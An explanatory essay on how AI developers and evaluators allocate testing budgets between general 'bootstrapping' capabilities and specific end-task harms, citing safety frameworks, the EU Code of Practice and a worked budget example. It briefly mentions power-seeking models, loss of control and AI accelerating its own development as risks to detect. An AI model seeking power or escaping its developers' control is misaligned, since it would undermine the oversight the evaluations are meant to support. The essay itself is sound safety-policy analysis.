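General skill does, however, justify some safeguards. Karnofsky argues that a model able to automate AI research would be especially attractive to steal, since it could help a state programme that was far behind to catch up. The developer should therefore protect the weights even against strong espionage agencies. He also recommends having a plan for detecting power-seeking models before AI can dramatically accelerate its own development, because many different risks could then arise quickly. A developer can use a test of AI research skill to decide when to take these steps, but the test is much less helpful for deciding which customer questions a model should refuse.

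### The case for end tasks

The main advantage of testing end tasks is that the results need less interpretation. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, favoured end tasks in a request for research proposals that closed in April 2025. It wanted tests on which a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm, as well as tests on which a low score would be reassuring. It preferred tests of cyberattacks to tests of general programming, and it most preferred tests that focused on the hardest parts of an attack.

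Despite this preference, Open Philanthropy also considered a few general capabilities worth testing. It included AI research in its list of priorities, partly because it expected that skill to appear before research skill in biology, chemistry or weapons development. It also included the ability to master unfamiliar competitive situations without special training, which is close to broad agency.

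End-task results are also easier to connect to an estimate of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These judgements can't be checked against many past cases, but a developer can compare them with the cost of a safeguard. It would be much harder to say how a ten-point rise on a programming benchmark should change the same estimate.

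This approach is limited because evaluators can only test for harms they have thought of. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria taken partly from aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their policies concentrated on fixed categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks. If a model enabled a new kind of harm, a company could follow its policy exactly and never run a relevant test.

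Evaluators can add new end tasks as they learn about new threats, and they can ask experts to look for unexpected uses of a model. This works best if the first incidents are small, and poorly if a harm is severe the first time it occurs. A bootstrapping test could show that a model was becoming able to do things no one had listed, but evaluators would still have to work out which harms to look for.

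OpenAI has started to test for this kind of possibility. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's description of EUREKA-Bench, an exploratory test of whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI runs the test because it is concerned that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate. The test scores a method's accuracy separately from its novelty, so a novel method that doesn't work should not count as a success.

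End-task tests can also miss danger from models that a company uses internally. A model might be poor at biology but help its developer train a successor that is excellent at it. Testing the successor would reveal the problem, but would leave the developer less time to prepare. If progress were fast enough, several successive models could pass through dangerous capability levels between one laboratory trial and the next.

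An end-task result can go out of date even if the model does not change. Karnofsky notes that restricting access to key materials and technologies could reduce the danger from a model that gives expert advice on weapons. New tools can increase it, so evaluators have to repeat the test when the restrictions or the available tools change.

### How current rules divide the work

Current rules mostly include both kinds of target. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code also has a separate, longer list of capabilities that could be sources of risk, including autonomy, long-term planning, learning new tasks, using tools, self-improvement and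 automating AI research.

The two lists overlap, since hacking and persuasion appear in both, but separating them is still useful. A signatory begins with the four named risks but must also look for other serious risks, and it can use the list of capabilities to decide where to look. The Code does not specify how much of a testing budget should go to each list.

Company frameworks mix bootstrapping capabilities and end tasks in different ways. OpenAI lists AI self-improvement beside harms such as weapons and cyberattacks, while Google DeepMind treats skill at machine-learning research as something that could increase several risks. Anthropic assesses automated research and misalignment in separate sections of its risk reports. It has also based safeguards on a particular harm. O'Brien and colleagues recount that it strengthened protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that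 the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons.

Some governance proposals sort risks only by harm. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts them into five broad areas, including crime, damage to critical systems and catastrophic risks. It still recommends testing dangerous capabilities before deployment when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

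METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, orders its tests by cost. A developer begins with general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, along with inexpensive tests of biology, hacking and AI research. If the model scores below every limit and the developer has not specially trained it on biological or chemical data, no further tests are necessary. Otherwise, the developer moves on to intensive tests of specific dangers.

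The condition about training data covers some of the specialised models that general tests would miss, such as a small model trained on genetic sequences. METR adds that biological design tools may need tests and safeguards beyond those in the template.

The template also ties different safeguards to different results. For weapons assistance, the developer must ensure that refusals and filters prevent meaningful help. For hacking, it studies whether the model would help attackers more than defenders, and may restrict access to verified users. For automated AI research, it needs much stronger protection against theft and a plan for keeping safety methods in step with the model's capabilities. Even using the model inside the company requires a safety case. At least for AI research, this is a good answer to the complaint that bootstrapping tests don't point to a safeguard, though a rise in general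 benchmark scores still leads only to more tests.

### Three ways to spend one budget

Suppose an evaluator has $10 million a year to test four new models for three listed harms. The prices below are invented. For each model, a thorough test of AI research and long tasks costs $1 million, a short version costs $250,000, and component tests for all three harms cost $500,000. A month-long trial of whether an agent can gain a capability it lacks costs $1.5 million. A full-task test of one model for one harm costs $2 million.

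| Suite | How it spends the $10 million | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | Thorough research and long-task tests, and a month-long trial, for all four models | Dangerous specialist tools; differences in hazardous knowledge; physical obstacles |
| End tasks | Component tests for all four models, and four full-task tests | Unlisted harms; ways for agents to gain missing skills; faster AI research inside a company |
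| Staged | Short general tests and component tests for all four models, one month-long trial, two full-task tests, and $1.5 million for experts to look for unlisted harms | Dangers that the cheap tests fail to detect; some dangers when many alarms occur together |

The bootstrapping suite would give the best information about whether agents can overcome their present limits. But it could not distinguish the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* from the unfiltered one, and it would not flag the drug-discovery system that produced toxic molecules. An evaluator who found that an agent could acquire many new skills would still not have directly measured how much the agent could help a novice in a laboratory.

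The end-task suite would measure some of those harms much better, but not all of them. Four models and three harms make 12 combinations, and the budget pays for full-task tests of only four. The evaluator could use the component tests to choose which four. The end-task suite would be more likely to miss an agent that failed every test at first but could obtain the missing knowledge with a month of effort, unless the full-task tests gave the agent the time and tools to do so.

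The staged suite covers more possibilities but examines each less thoroughly. If the cheap tests detect 80% of dangerous models, and the full-task tests detect 90% of the dangerous models that reach them, the two stages together detect 72%. The evaluator could lower the alarm thresholds to miss fewer models, but would then need more full-task tests. Since capabilities tend to rise together, several alarms may also go off at once. If all four models triggered the alarms for both biology and hacking, the evaluator would need eight full-task tests but could run only two. For the other six, the developers would have to add safeguards without a direct measurement, delay the models, or accept an untested risk.
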